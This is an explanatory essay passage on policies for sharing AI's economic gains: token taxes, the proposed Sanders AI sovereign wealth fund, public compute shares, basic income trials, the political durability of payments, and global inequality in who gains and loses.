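AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies often charge customers by the token. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez propose adding a tax to those charges. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that charged $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents in tax. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, wherever the data centre is.

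AI companies would have an incentive to underreport tokens, so Irwin and colleagues would require the cloud company running the model to check the reported number against its own records. If that did not work, the AI company would pay a standard amount based on average use of similar models. Norway uses this method to stop oil companies from understating their income. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do the first two methods reliably. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a free model on its own computers.

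A larger gap is that the proposal taxes only final customers. Irwin and colleagues exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced 100 claims handlers with AI agents would therefore pay no token tax on them. If a billion people each paid $10 a month for AI, a 10 percent tax would raise $12 billion a year, or $12 per user. A general consumption tax would raise much more, since it would also apply to the insurance policies the AI agents helped to sell.

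Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing the computations behind them, because a more efficient model needs fewer computations to do the same work and would be taxed less. But their tax is a percentage of the token price. If competition leads companies to pass efficiency gains on to customers through lower token prices, the tax on the same work will fall too. A fixed fee per token would avoid this problem.

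#### Owning the AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest American AI companies, as his office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) reports that the bill would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public's interests. Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to receive 5 percent of that in dividends each year, enough to pay every American about $1,000. The plan would also fund housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

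A 5 percent dividend on $7 trillion would give the fund $350 billion a year, about 2 percent of the roughly $18 trillion that American workers earn. Even that is optimistic, since the biggest technology companies pay out about 1 percent of their market value or less. The fund could replace a large share of wages only if the companies grew enormously. People would need it most in that case, so it would work better as insurance than as an income today.

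A fund that held only AI companies would be incomplete insurance. If those companies competed fiercely, they might earn little while the hospitals, banks and manufacturers using their models made most of the money. The fund would then own the wrong kind of capital, as landowners did in the age of cotton mills.

Norway's oil fund avoids this risk by owning small parts of thousands of companies around the world. Norway built it over decades by taxing its oil companies heavily. The fund now holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend only about 3 percent of it a year, which comes to more than $10,000 per person. It spends the money on public services instead of sending out cheques. A country starting an AI fund today would wait a long time for similar results, unless it took a large stake at the beginning, as Sanders proposes.

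British member of Parliament Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), he argues that Britain should help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it. OpenAI wants a public fund that gives a stake to every citizen, including those with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reports that the company also suggests taxing AI earnings and raising taxes on top earners' investment gains.

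OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI has since awarded grants to 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder to insure them against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it restricted that company's products. Public ownership could also give a president great influence over the industry through nominations to the commission.

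#### Sharing out compute

Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns from it. A government could own data centres and rent them out, or give each citizen a right to some computing time that they could use or sell.

Such a share would be worth very little today. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100 processors, or one for every 500 people worldwide. At a rental price of $2 an hour, one processor brings in about $17,500 a year, so an equal share would be worth $35 per person before subtracting the cost of electricity and the chips. If the number of chips tripled every year for four years and rents stayed the same, the share would grow to about $2,800. But rents would probably fall as chips became plentiful, unless demand for AI grew just as quickly.

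#### Basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4 trillion a year, or 13 percent of current output. If output tripled, the same payment would cost a little over 4 percent of it.

Trials suggest people use such payments sensibly. In Texas and Illinois, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who received $50 a month. The larger payments led people to work only one or two hours a week less. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but neither change lasted.

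In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave adults in some villages about 75 cents a day. After two years, researchers found that people were working about as much as before, though more had moved from paid jobs to their own businesses. Those who expected payments for 12 years built up their businesses more than those who expected them for two. A payment may therefore do more good if people trust it to continue.

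These trials mostly address the old worry that people will stop working if they receive money for nothing. If machines could do the work anyway, society would lose less when people chose not to do it. This would make a generous basic income easier to defend than in the past. But the people in the trials could still look for jobs, and the money came from outside their communities. No trial has tested what happens when most of a country depends on payments for life.

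### Would the payments continue?

Rich societies do not always pay for things they can easily afford. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history which argues that large reductions in inequality have come only from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. The growth of welfare states after 1960 is a partial counterexample, because welfare spending in most of these countries more than doubled as a share of output during decades of peace. But governments and employers needed workers throughout that period, and much of the money went to pensions that workers had paid for.

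Kulveit and colleagues expect people who live on public payments to lose influence even if they remain comfortable. These people would all depend on the same government, whereas a worker who falls out with an employer can look for another. They would have to protect their income through politics, and rulers have usually made concessions to people they needed or feared.

Alaska shows how secure such a payment is when the recipients can vote. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled that he could. Two years after the cut, Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised them larger dividends. He then tried to cut the state university's funding by about $130 million while defending the dividend.

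Votes therefore partly protected the dividend, but at the expense of other things people needed. And an Alaskan who lost $1,000 could still earn a living, but someone with no other income could lose their home after a similar cut.

People competing for shares of a fixed fund might also turn against one another's ways of life. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the government would have to decide who received what, so each group would have reason to argue that others deserved less. Suppose 100 people split $1,000 a week equally. If ten of them persuade the government to double their payments to $20, the other 90 will get $8.89 each.

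Paying everyone the same amount by law would remove much of this temptation, because nobody could get more by criticising a neighbour. But equal payments would be unfair to someone who needs a wheelchair and daily care, and any exception for greater need would bring back arguments about who deserved more. Residents might also see every newcomer, and even every child, as someone who made their share smaller.

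Governments could make payments harder to cut by writing the formula into a constitution or by giving each person shares. Irwin and colleagues want laws on taxing AI to pass before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. That prospect is a good reason to act early, but these protections would still depend on courts and officials willing to enforce them.

### Gains in a few countries, losses in many

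Most income from AI could be earned in the United States and China, while people lose work everywhere. A displaced worker in Manila, unlike one in Ohio, could not vote for a share of American AI profits.

Call centres and similar businesses in the Philippines employ about 1.8 million people and earn about $38 billion a year, mostly from foreign companies. If half of this business went to AI, the country would lose $19 billion a year. To raise that much from a 10 percent token tax, Filipinos would have to spend $190 billion a year on AI, or about 40 percent of everything their country produces.

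Irwin and colleagues argue that taxing AI where people use it would let countries without AI companies share the gains. This would help a country whose people buy a lot of AI services, but it would not help much with lost exports. The AI that replaced a Filipino call centre would be serving customers in America, so the tax would be collected there. Powerful countries could also oppose the tax. When several European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a large group of countries, such as the European Union, could resist this pressure better than one country alone.

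Rich countries could pay people abroad directly at little cost. The $350 billion that Sanders hopes to share among Americans could instead give nearly 1.3 billion of the world's poorest people the 75 cents a day that villagers in Kenya received. But rich countries' record on aid is not encouraging. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for them to give 0.7 percent of their national income in aid, and on average they still give less than half of that.

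Poor countries could still benefit from cheaper services. People in a village without a doctor could get good medical advice from an AI model on a phone, and companies already release capable models that anyone can download for free. Cheaper services could improve many lives without a transfer of money, although they would not replace lost wages.

Drago and Laine fear that the result would be a "global caste system" in which people's living standards depended on where they were born. They think even the United States would find it politically difficult to extend a basic income to foreigners. They also expect rich countries to admit fewer immigrants, since they have admitted them mainly for their labour. In the nineteenth century, millions of Europeans who could not make a living on the land moved to American cities where their labour was in demand. People displaced by AI in poor countries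 might have no such place to go.
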